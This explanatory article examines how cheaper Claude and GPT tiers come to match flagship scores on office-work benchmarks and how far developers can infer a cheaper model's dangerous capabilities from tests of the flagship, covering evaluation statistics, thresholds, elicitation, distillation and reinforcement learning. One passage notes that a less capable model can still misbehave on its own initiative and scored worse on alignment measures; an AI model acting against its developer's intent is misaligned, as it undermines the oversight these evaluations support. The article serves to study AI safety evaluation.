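# Cheaper AI models that match flagship scores, and what this means for testing dangerous capabilities

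## Model tiers, benchmark scores and the inference from one model to another

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually sell several of them at once. They group these models into tiers by price and, usually, size. The flagship is the most capable model a developer offers at a given time. Models in lower tiers respond faster and cost less, but they used to produce lower-quality work. During 2026, however, several cheaper models matched or nearly matched flagships on tests of office and professional work.

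Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The most thorough of these tests need human experts and volunteers, so a developer may reserve them for its most capable model and judge the cheaper ones largely by comparison with it. This approach seemed reasonable while the cheaper models were plainly weaker, but it needs a closer look once they score as well as the top model on office work.

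### Tiers, prices and size

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge more for the text a model generates (output) than for the text it reads (input). Anthropic has four Claude tiers. Mythos and Fable share the top one, followed by Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes the tiers as different balances of intelligence, speed and cost. OpenAI's tiers are Astra, Sol and Luna. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Google's Gemini family also has a cheaper tier, named Flash.

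List prices at Anthropic and OpenAI line up closely, in US dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Released | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
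| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The Fable and Opus prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, the Sonnet price from Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the Astra and Sol prices from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. The prices of the two cheapest models come from *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* by the software developer Willison (2026), who notes that Haiku's price rises fivefold for prompts longer than 100,000 tokens.

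The table omits Mythos because it is the same underlying model as Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access and do beneficial work in those fields. Both versions of this flagship model have the same price.

The price column is a poor guide to the models' relative sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and developers rarely publish it for their commercial models. Opus 4.1, an older model, still costs $15 and $75, nearly four times as much as Opus 5.5. Customers pay double for faster responses from Opus 5.5, which matches Fable's standard price, and half if they can wait for their results, which matches Sonnet's.

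Prices also change for reasons that have little to do with model size. OpenAI attributed the lower prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna to better caching and running the models more efficiently, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). The token, the unit of pricing, also varies between models. Willison found that Haiku 5.5 counts the same long prompt as about 1.25 times as many tokens as its predecessor did. Equally priced models can differ in ability. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work with chess-style ratings, Haiku 5.5 scored 1620 and Luna 1437, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026).

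Knowing a model's parameter count would be of limited help in judging its ability, because models of a given size keep getting more capable. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected results for more than 5,000 openly downloadable models and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. The size a model needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The direction of this trend is hard to dispute, but the best model in the collection averaged only 52%, so the evidence concerns models well short of the frontier, and Puri concedes that developers may have tuned some of them to the tests.

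### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The score depends on how able the model is and on how hard the tasks are. A standard formula from the theory of educational testing combines the two:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, which has no natural unit. The number a sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50% for any value of a.

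Now take a = 1.5, a cheaper model with ability 2 and a flagship with ability 3. On tasks of difficulty 0, the cheaper model's chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 95%, and the flagship's is 1 / (1 + exp(−4.5)), or about 99%. Harder tasks give a very different picture of the same two models:

| Difficulty of the tasks | Cheaper model (ability 2) | Flagship (ability 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99% |
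| 2.5 | 32% | 68% |
| 4 | 5% | 18% |

Most buyers would call the models equal on the easy tasks. With a hundred questions, the expected difference is four right answers, not much more than luck could produce. At difficulty 4, the flagship succeeds almost four times as often as the other model. Yet in every row, the flagship's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times the other model's. This constant advantage makes little difference in percentage points when both success rates are near 100% or near zero.

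A test is saturated when the strongest models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. A related problem in tests for dangerous capabilities is that every strong model reaches the pass mark. One example is a set of AI-research tasks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published with the model in June. Anthropic had set the pass marks according to how many hours a person would need to achieve the same result, up to 40. Recent frontier models had passed the highest mark on every task but one, so Anthropic no longer relies on the set to show that a model is below the company's threshold for automated AI research. However, several of the tasks have no maximum score and are still useful for ranking models.

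The formula is also limited because it gives each model a single ability, while real models have many. A model could have ability 3 at spreadsheets and ability 1 at attacking software. Equal scores on office work can therefore mislead for two unrelated reasons. The office test may be too easy to separate the models, or it may accurately measure a skill that has little to do with the danger. A harder office test would fix only the first problem.

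### Testing for danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do work that would contribute to severe harm. Many are automated. The model receives a task, some tools and a time limit, and the result is graded by a program or against a scoring guide. Others depend on people. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how far participants get with and without the model's help. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to provide dangerous assistance.

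Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it when it could replace the scarce world-class specialists that even a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. For models it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic applies automated filters that screen requests in real time, limits exemptions from those filters, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and guards against theft of the model.

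Ruling a capability out is easier than ruling it in. If a dangerous project requires a skill that a model clearly lacks, the model cannot complete the project, and a single well-run test can show this. Passing the test shows much less, because the project has other requirements. For example, one of Anthropic's tests has models design RNA sequences from a small set of measurements, and the company calls success on it necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological sequences.

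Many current models have dangerous capabilities that testing has neither ruled out nor ruled in. Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 on a set of virology questions with images, about twice the expert average of 0.221. Anthropic still said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed CB-1, but applied the safeguards anyway. Treating a model as having a capability is therefore a precaution and doesn't establish that the model has it.

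### The bounding argument

Human trials and expert red-teaming are expensive, and developers release new models every few weeks. Anthropic ran neither for Sonnet 5's chemical and biological assessment, on the ground that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, the highest level that any of its models had reached. It relied partly on what may be called a bounding argument. In general form:

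1. The developer has judged its most capable model to be below a threshold.
2. On the relevant tests, the cheaper model does no better than that model.
3. The cheaper model's dangerous ability is therefore no greater.
4. The cheaper model is therefore below the threshold too.

For AI research, Anthropic wrote that its analysis of Claude Mythos 5 "bounds the case for Sonnet 5". It reasoned similarly about Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

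The logic is sound, even when the cheaper model equals the flagship rather than falling below it. If the flagship is comfortably below the threshold, so is a model that matches it. However, the argument carries over any mistake in the original verdict on the flagship, and it no longer applies once the flagship is over the threshold. It depends mostly on the inference from scores to ability, between steps 2 and 3, which holds only under certain conditions.

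For the inference from one model to another to hold, the tests have to cover the dangerous skill. Anthropic based its verdict on Mythos 5 mainly on two observations rather than on benchmarks. These were that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of capability progress, and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The company ran no new staff survey for Sonnet 5, and applied both conclusions to it because it scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated AI-research test. That is persuasive as long as the automated tests track whatever makes a model useful to a senior researcher. The tests can track this less accurately when the gap between the two models' scores is wide than when it is narrow.

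The ranking of the models also has to hold in every risk area, and there are exceptions even within one company's line-up. In Anthropic's comparison, Sonnet 5 did better than both Opus models at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble correctly, at least when it worked by reasoning alone. Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA test, predicting the sequences' properties. Anthropic replied, in effect, that this was only one component, and that Haiku struggled to turn those predictions into new designs and to do long, open-ended research. That is a fair answer, but it relies on results from direct tests of Haiku, which a comparison of general ability would not have supplied.

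Comparing two models' scores also depends on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools, time and training, to bring out the best a model can do. A low score may result from a weak model or from poor elicitation, so the evaluator has to elicit both models equally well. Anthropic took some care with this in Sonnet 5's chemical and biological tests. It included a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests, tried several versions saved during training, and reported the highest score on each test.

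A model can still score low by accident. Sonnet 5 scored 0.79 on one long virology task, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. During that run, outside databases limited the model's requests and made three subtasks impossible. Anthropic also found that the model had skipped steps that the scoring guide rewards, and did not interpret the low score as a real loss of ability.

More help can also close a gap between models. In the original RNA test, Sonnet 5 did not consistently reach the Opus models' level. Anthropic repeated the test with more time, a larger token allowance and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, an older top-tier model. Sonnet 5 improved on every measure and performed about as well as Opus 4.8, which had received the same help.

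When prices differ, "equally well" can mean with equal attempts or with equal money. At list prices, the money that buys one token from Fable 5.2 buys 80 from Haiku 5.5. In the worked example, the cheaper model solved the hardest tasks 5% of the time and the flagship 18%. With five attempts, the cheaper model's chance of at least one success rises to about 22% if the attempts are independent. Attempts are seldom independent, since a model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason, and a would-be attacker must also be able to recognise the attempt that worked. But comparing the models at one attempt each will understate what a cheap model can do for someone with a fixed budget.

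An upper bound on a model's capability doesn't establish how likely the model is to misbehave on its own initiative. That tendency need not fall with capability, and Anthropic acknowledges that a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk. Sonnet 5 did worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models on the company's own measures of alignment, which assess whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

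### Two opposite errors

A cheap model is not necessarily a safe one. Haiku 5.5 costs an eightieth as much as Fable 5.2, yet Anthropic treats it as meeting CB-1. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* reports that it is also the first Haiku with built-in safeguards against a narrow set of high-risk cybersecurity requests. Puri argues more broadly against rules that single out models by the computing power behind them. He estimated the computing needs of disinformation, voice-cloning and similar campaigns, and found that ordinary consumer hardware could run nearly all of them with models of under 30 billion parameters. He admits that nobody has fully shown that such small models are good enough. These campaigns also do harm through volume and need far less expertise than building a weapon or carrying out a serious network intrusion, so his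 result is only weak evidence about those threats.

Matching a flagship's scores on office tasks doesn't show that a cheap model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes the model's performance as close to that of Opus 4.8, but its ability at cybersecurity tasks as much lower than that of the current Opus models. Both are the seller's own claims, and they are compatible because the tests behind them measure different skills.

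Too much caution also has a downside. The broader safeguards on Opus 5.5 restrict biology research that could do good as well as harm. Anthropic did not apply them to Sonnet 5.5 because it estimated that the model was well below Opus 5.5 in its ability to help develop new weapons. If Anthropic had relied on the models' scores on office tasks instead, it might have blocked biologists from using the cheaper model for legitimate work, with no gain in safety.

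## Office-work scores of Claude Sonnet and Opus in 2026

Three times in 2026, Anthropic released a Sonnet model that matched the Opus model of about the same date on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. Their scores were too close to separate the two tiers, though Opus costs roughly twice as much per token. But Opus did better on some other office tests, and in June Anthropic had a stronger class of model that clearly beat both.

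### How OpenAI built GDPval

The tasks come from GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025 to measure how well models do work that people are paid for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Each sector is represented by about five occupations, those with the highest total wages among occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses and software developers.

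Professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work. They needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Every task went through at least three human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220, five per occupation. The professionals estimated that the median public task takes five hours and the longest takes 100.

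Experts in the relevant occupation read the request and its files, then ranked unlabelled work by models and a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers collected three answers per model for each task and had three people grade each answer. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits (OpenAI's often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name). Claude Opus 4.1 did best, equalling or beating the human professional in 47.6% of cases. It stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Experts' rankings reflect both qualities, so two models can earn the same score with different strengths.

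The experts also disagreed with each other a good deal. Patwardhan and colleagues coded each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their verdicts, averaged over all cases. Agreement was 70.8% between two human experts and 65.7% between the human experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5. Two graders tossing coins would reach 50%.

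The automated grader agreed less with the experts when it judged strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to distinguish from a professional's. Sonnet and Opus are both strong and come from the same developer, so a grader has fewer differences to judge them by. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

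GDPval also leaves out some of what makes office work hard, because each request contains the full context and the model gets one attempt without any conversation. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. If a flagship is better at understanding vague instructions, its scores on the standard tasks would barely reflect that.

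### What Artificial Analysis changed

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, runs the 220 public tasks under the name GDPval-AA. It uses models as judges, mostly to compare two models' work with each other rather than with a professional's. Each model being tested works in a harness called Stirrup, which provides a computer environment, web access and a way to submit files.

Artificial Analysis has changed the test since then. According to systems-analysis.ru's reference article *GDPval-AA v2*, the first version allowed 100 turns per task and used one judge, Gemini 3 Pro. A turn is one message from the model and any tools it calls. Version 2, from mid-June 2026, allows 250 turns, uses a panel of three judges and runs on updated software. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reset the rating scale so that the human professionals' own work scores about 1000. By late November, Artificial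 Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* described a version 2.1, which fixes the scale by setting the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The company now reports GDPval-AA separately from its main index.

Ratings from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. Opus 4.8 scored 1890 on the first version and 1638 on version 2, a drop of 252 points. The decline from Sonnet 4.6's 1633 in February to Sonnet 5's 1618 in June therefore doesn't mean that Sonnet got worse.

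Ratings change even within a version because they depend on which other models are in the pool. Fable 5, which ran with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, was rated 1818 when version 2 launched, 1769 two weeks later, and about 1756 in July. Opus 4.8 fell from 1638 to 1603 in those first two weeks, so the gap between the two models changed much less, from 180 points to 166. Ratings are therefore best compared between models on the same version and date. Haiku 5.5's rating of 1620 in October does not show that the cheapest Claude tier caught up with the middle one in four months, even though it is almost identical to Sonnet 5's rating in June.

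### From ratings to win rates

GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, and only the difference between two of them has a direct meaning:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

The February models were 27 points apart, which gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−27/400)), or about 54%. The 15-point gap in June gives 52%, and the 151-point gap between Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 gives 70%.

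If two equally good models met once on each of the 220 tasks, without ties, these direct comparisons alone would leave a 95% uncertainty of about 46 rating points in each direction. The standard error of the win rate would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 220), or about 3.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval would extend 1.96 times as far, about 6.6 percentage points either side of 50%. A win rate of 56.6% corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log10(0.566 / 0.434), or 46 points. Distinguishing a 15-point lead from zero would take about 2,000 independent comparisons.

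The published intervals can be narrower because each model is compared with many others, and all the results help to place it. On the first version, systems-analysis.ru gives about 25 to 40 points either way for each model's rating. But these intervals are for single ratings. If the errors in two ratings are independent, the interval for the difference is about 1.4 times as wide, or 35 to 57 points either way.

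Extra comparisons also add less information than independent ones would, because Artificial Analysis currently runs each task only once per model. If a model happens to produce a bad spreadsheet, every comparison of that model on that task uses the same spreadsheet. An interval that treats those comparisons as independent will be too narrow, and it won't account for any bias the judges share.

Random errors by the judges also make models look more alike than they are, which matters more for claims of equality. If experts would prefer the flagship's work on 70% of tasks, but the judges reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random, the flagship would win 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%, and its lead would shrink from 147 rating points to 70. Such errors can't create the near-tie between Sonnet and Opus by themselves, though. With the same error rate, a measured win rate of 52% would correspond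 to a true one of about 54%.

A shared preference for good presentation is harder to rule out. In the original GDPval study, a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mostly for formatting errors, raised its win rate by five percentage points. The study used human graders and compared GPT-5's work with human work, but the gain is larger than Sonnet's lead over Opus in any of the three pairs. Small differences on this test may reflect presentation as much as the quality of the analysis.

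The human baseline should also be treated with some caution. Sonnet 5's rating is 618 points above the professionals' level, which implies it would win 97% of comparisons with them. The best model in OpenAI's study won or tied fewer than half of its comparisons. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but some of the difference may come from replacing human graders with models and from applying the formula across such a wide gap.

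### The three Sonnet and Opus pairs

The ratings for each pair are as follows:

| Date (2026) | Version of the test | Sonnet | Opus | Sonnet's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | First | 4.6: 1633 | 4.6: 1606 | 54% |
| June | Second | 5: 1618 | 4.8: 1603 | 52% |
| September | Probably second | 5.5: 1844 | 5.5: 1846 | 49.7% |

The February figures appear in Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* had the same two numbers in March, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ahead of both at 1667. By 1 July, the first-version leaderboard reproduced by systems-analysis.ru had Sonnet 4.6 at 1676 and Opus 4.6 at 1619. This 57-point gap implies a 58% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and is about as large as chance would easily explain. Sonnet 4.6 may really have been a little better than Opus 4.6 at these tasks.

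Anthropic's system card gives Sonnet 5 a June rating of 1618 and calls the result a statistical tie with Opus 4.8. The launch announcement lists 1615, a trivial difference. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) puts the model "just ahead" of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's score is higher, but with an uncertainty of 46 points either way, its true win rate against Opus 4.8 could be anywhere from about 46% to 59%. Either model could therefore have a small lead, but this range rules out a gap like the one between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.

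Sonnet 5 reached this rating at its highest effort setting. It took around three times as many turns as earlier Anthropic models on Artificial Analysis' two tests of office work. On GDPval-AA, it took around six times as many turns as it did at its lowest setting. The higher turn limit in version 2 probably suits a model that takes so many turns, though nobody has shown how much it helped.

The extra work cancels part of the price advantage. Across its whole index, Artificial Analysis calculated that Sonnet 5 cost $2.29 per task at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about 15% more than Opus 4.8. Anthropic later made an introductory price of $2 and $10 permanent. If all token charges fell in proportion, Sonnet 5 would cost about $1.53 per task, compared with roughly $2 for Opus. It would then be about a quarter cheaper per task, although its price per token is 60%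 lower.

In September, the reported ratings were 1844 for Sonnet 5.5 and 1846 for Opus 5.5. The two-point difference is meaningless in practice, because it would take more than 100,000 independent comparisons to distinguish it from zero. The rating also doesn't account for the resources Sonnet 5.5 uses to reach it.

This pair probably comes from version 2, since *AIトレンド*, Artificial Analysis' Japanese trends page, lists that version in release 4.3 of the company's index. Both tiers' scores rose by more than 220 points between June and September. Some of the rise may come from changes in measurement, because the pool of models had changed and Artificial Analysis (2026) announced upgrades to its grading infrastructure on 4 September. The comparison between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much the two tiers had improved since June.

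### Other office tests

Anthropic's Real-World Finance v2 gives the clearest support for the GDPval-AA result. It has 294 tasks typical of finance professionals' work, such as building and auditing financial models. Two models attempt the same task, and Opus 4.8 decides which result is better. Sonnet 5 scored 1219, against 1222 for Opus 4.8 and 1207 for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic again calls a statistical tie. Opus 4.8 was grading its own work, but if it favoured its own answers, a fairer judge would have put Sonnet 5 ahead. The possible bias therefore does not undermine the finding that the cheaper model performed about as well.

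The same test shows that Elo ratings don't always match win rates. Sonnet 5 was rated 219 points above Sonnet 4.6, which implies a 78% win rate, but it won 69% of their comparisons. Anthropic fitted the ratings to results against several opponents and held some older models at their previously published values, so the gap between two models need not match their head-to-head results. This matters less for the tie with Opus 4.8, because a three-point gap implies a win rate of almost exactly 50%, and the gap would still be small even if it were considerably distorted.

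Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on the February version of the finance test, which had about 50 tasks that Anthropic graded mainly against scoring guides. The result was different in June, possibly because Sonnet had improved, but the tasks and grading had also changed. On Finance Agent, a Vals AI test of research in company filings, Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.3% and Opus 4.6 scored 60.05%. The two models were practically equal on OSWorld-Verified, which tests operating a computer with mouse and keyboard, including editing documents and managing files. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 72.5% of first attempts and Opus 4.6 on 72.7%.

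Toolathlon is the main office test on which Opus kept its lead. Its 108 tasks cover office work, online shops, data analysis and web research, with 604 tools across 32 applications. A program checks whether the model produced exactly the right result. Anthropic ran every task three times. On average, Sonnet 5 succeeded 54.3% of the time and Opus 4.8 59.9%. The other two scores, converted here from percentages into numbers of tasks, show where the models differ:

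| Model | Average success | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49.4% | 65 | 41 |
| Opus 4.6 | 56.8% | 72 | 51 |
| Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 68 | 44 |
| Opus 4.8 | 59.9% | 73 | 52 |
| Fable 5 | 61.7% | 74 | 60 |
| Mythos 5 | 61.7% | 72 | 63 |

Sonnet 5 solved nearly as many tasks as Opus 4.8 when given three tries, but it was less consistent. Of the tasks it solved at least once, it solved 65% every time, compared with 71% for Opus 4.8, 81% for Fable 5 and 88% for Mythos 5. The gap was similar for the previous versions, at 63% for Sonnet 4.6 and 71% for Opus 4.6. Sonnet improved between February and June mostly by solving more tasks at least once, rather than by becoming more consistent. Its lower consistency could matter a lot in a long project where one failed step spoils the rest.

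The task counts are small, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 give a rough idea of the noise, since their counts differ by two or three tasks even though they are the same underlying model. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 differ by five tasks in one column and eight in the other. That gap alone would be weak evidence that Opus is better, but Opus also led on every measure in the earlier pair. About a quarter of the tasks are impossible as published, and Anthropic left them in. Excluding those, Sonnet 5 succeeded on around 72% of tasks and Opus 4.8 on around 80%, a somewhat wider gap than in the headline figures.

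Opus 4.8 was also slightly better at reading charts, a narrower office skill. On ChartMuseum, a set of 1,162 questions about real charts, it scored 89.7% and Sonnet 5 scored 86.7% when both could run code and crop the images. Without those tools, the scores were 75.8% and 70.1%, a gap almost twice as large.

OfficeQA doesn't settle whether Sonnet 5 matches Opus 4.8. Databricks, a data company, built the test around historical US Treasury bulletins, and the model has to find the right tables and calculate an exact answer. Sonnet 5 scored 73.3% on the full set and 59.4% on a harder subset of 133 questions, up from 68.7% and 53.4% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic averaged five trials for Sonnet 5 but ran only one for Opus 4.8. A single trial on 133 questions has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a modest gap between Sonnet and Opus would be hard to detect. The Sonnet models ran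 out of output space before giving an answer in roughly 9% to 15% of attempts, and Anthropic counted these as wrong.

Sonnet matched Opus on GDPval-AA in all three pairs, on Real-World Finance v2 in June, and on OSWorld-Verified in February. Opus was ahead on Toolathlon, chart reading and the first finance test, while Sonnet 4.6 led on Finance Agent. Differences in grading don't account for all of these results. Toolathlon fits the explanation that automated checks for exact results show a gap where judges choosing the better of two documents see a tie. OSWorld-Verified does not fit, because its scoring depends on completing the task and the models still came out equal.

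Which model scores higher can also depend on the effort setting. On MCP-Atlas, a test of work with connected software tools, Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.3% at maximum effort. Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at maximum effort but 62.7% at the next setting down. For a buyer, the fair comparison is probably each model at the setting that suits it best, within the same budget. Comparing both at the same named setting doesn't guarantee that.

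### A stronger class above Opus

Each of the three pairs compares a new Sonnet with an Opus from about the same time, but that Opus may not be Anthropic's most capable model. In June the most capable model was Mythos 5, which the company also offered as Fable 5. Fable 5 had a rating of 1769 on GDPval-AA, so it would be expected to beat Sonnet 5 about 70% of the time. On Real-World Finance v2, it won 69% of its comparisons with Sonnet 5. The two tests use different tasks and judges, so Fable 5's lead is unlikely to be a fluke.

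Fable's lead also shows that GDPval-AA could still separate better models from worse ones in June, so saturation alone doesn't explain the tie between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The two models may still differ in skills the test didn't require.

Artificial Analysis noted at the time that Fable 5 was not generally available. Opus 4.8 was the strongest Claude model most customers could buy, and Sonnet 5 did much of their office work about as well. But Anthropic's bounding argument on AI research relied on Mythos 5, which Sonnet 5 had not matched on office work either.

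In February, by contrast, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as its most powerful model. It chose Sonnet 4.6's safety level by reference to Opus 4.6, after automated tests put Sonnet at or below Opus's level. Opus 4.6 was also the model that Sonnet 4.6 matched on office work.

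## How cheaper models reach flagship scores: Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol

Developers have three main ways to bring a cheaper model up to a flagship's scores. They can train it on a stronger model's output, train it by trial and error on tasks like those in the test, or let it do more work on each task. Only training changes the model itself, and the extra work has to be paid for every time.

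Most developers combine these methods and publish too little for outsiders to separate their effects, but the cost of running the models gives some clues. At its highest effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly matches Opus 5.5 on a broad set of tests but costs more per task than Opus does. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol reportedly matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

### Learning from a stronger model

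Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer collects a large set of prompts and has the teacher answer each one, often several times. It throws out answers that fail a check and trains the student to reproduce the rest. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of the tokens y1 to yT, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −[log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + … + log p(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1)]

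Here p is the probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given everything before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. The student therefore gets feedback on every step of a worked solution, which is far more guidance than being told only whether the final answer is right. Developers also use strong models to write practice problems, documents and sample conversations. All of this material is called synthetic data.

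Anthropic trained Sonnet 5 partly on synthetic data from other models, according to the model's system card. The card's account of the training data doesn't name those models or specify how much they contributed, so it doesn't establish that Opus or Mythos was among them. Generating training data for Sonnet would be an obvious way to use either model.

Anthropic tries to stop outsiders from distilling its models, which indirectly suggests that it thinks distillation works. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a safeguard called preserved thinking, which stops some customers from editing the model's earlier context. Anthropic says this makes it harder to copy the model's abilities through large-scale distillation. Constantin's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 is the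 first Sonnet with anti-distillation safeguards, so Anthropic presumably considers its cheaper model worth copying too. These safeguards don't prevent Anthropic from distilling its own models.

A published experiment shows how well a student model can do and how the result can mislead. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned small open models to extract relations from text, such as who was born where. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of correct relations that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. On a set of biographical texts labelled by humans, the small models reached 0.92 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.83. Averaged over that set and a collection of fiction, the small models' lead was much larger, at 0.833 to 0.578.

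GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled the fiction. GPT-5.4's two figures imply that it scored only about 0.33 on the fiction. A small model trained on GPT-4o's labels can do well on such a test by learning GPT-4o's labelling patterns, including its mistakes. The human-labelled result is therefore better evidence of real ability, and it shows a much smaller lead.

### Training on the kind of task tested

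In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a programming task, and the one that passes gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. A common method weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward, which here is 0.1, so the success gets +0.9 and each failure gets −0.1.

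If all ten attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. A small model must therefore already succeed at some attempts before this method can help, and distillation can get it to that point. Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can grade the attempts, as with software that must pass a set of tests. A consultant's report is harder to grade, though a developer can have a second model grade it using a scoring guide.

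Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests multi-step professional work through text commands, while Sonnet 5 scored 10.3%. The two models came out three months apart and have the same list price. Such a large gain on tasks a program can grade suggests targeted reinforcement learning, but a better base model could also produce it.

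Sonnet 5 improved unevenly over Sonnet 4.6, and much of the progress seems to have been in using tools well. On FrontierCode, a set of 150 software engineering tasks, its score rose from 15.1 to 38.8. On questions about professional PDF documents, its score rose from 78.6% to 81.6% with tools but only from 66.9% to 67.5% without them. On a test of recreating industrial parts from images, it improved only when it had tools. But better tool use doesn't explain all of the progress, because Sonnet 5 also gained almost nine percentage points without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions.

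Christou and Tsoumakas provide cleaner evidence that training for a task can make up for a model's small size, although they trained their models on correct answers rather than with reinforcement learning. On general texts, their best model under a billion parameters averaged 0.83, ahead of both GPT-5.4 (0.69) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.66). RoBERTa, a much older type of language model, also beat both commercial models after training on the task. The comparison favoured the small models because the commercial ones received minimal instructions and no examples. Christou and Tsoumakas say the result does not mean that small models are stronger in general.

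Training on one narrow skill couldn't produce a tie on GDPval-AA, because the benchmark covers too many occupations. But its tasks are public and share a format, so a developer could train on thousands of similar ones without copying any of them. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, though it doesn't list the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. If Anthropic did train Sonnet this way, the model would be better at that kind of work, but its score would be a poorer guide to its ability at other kinds.

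### More work per task

Developers let customers set a model's reasoning effort, which controls how much text it generates while working. With more text, a model can try another approach, check a calculation or open the finished file and correct it. Artificial Analysis combines ten tests of office work, coding, knowledge and reasoning into an Intelligence Index. On the same version of this index, Sonnet 5 scored 24 at low effort (*Claude Sonnet 5 (Low)の知能、性能、料金の分析*) and 38 at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis' comparison of Sonnet 5 with GPT-6 Astra).

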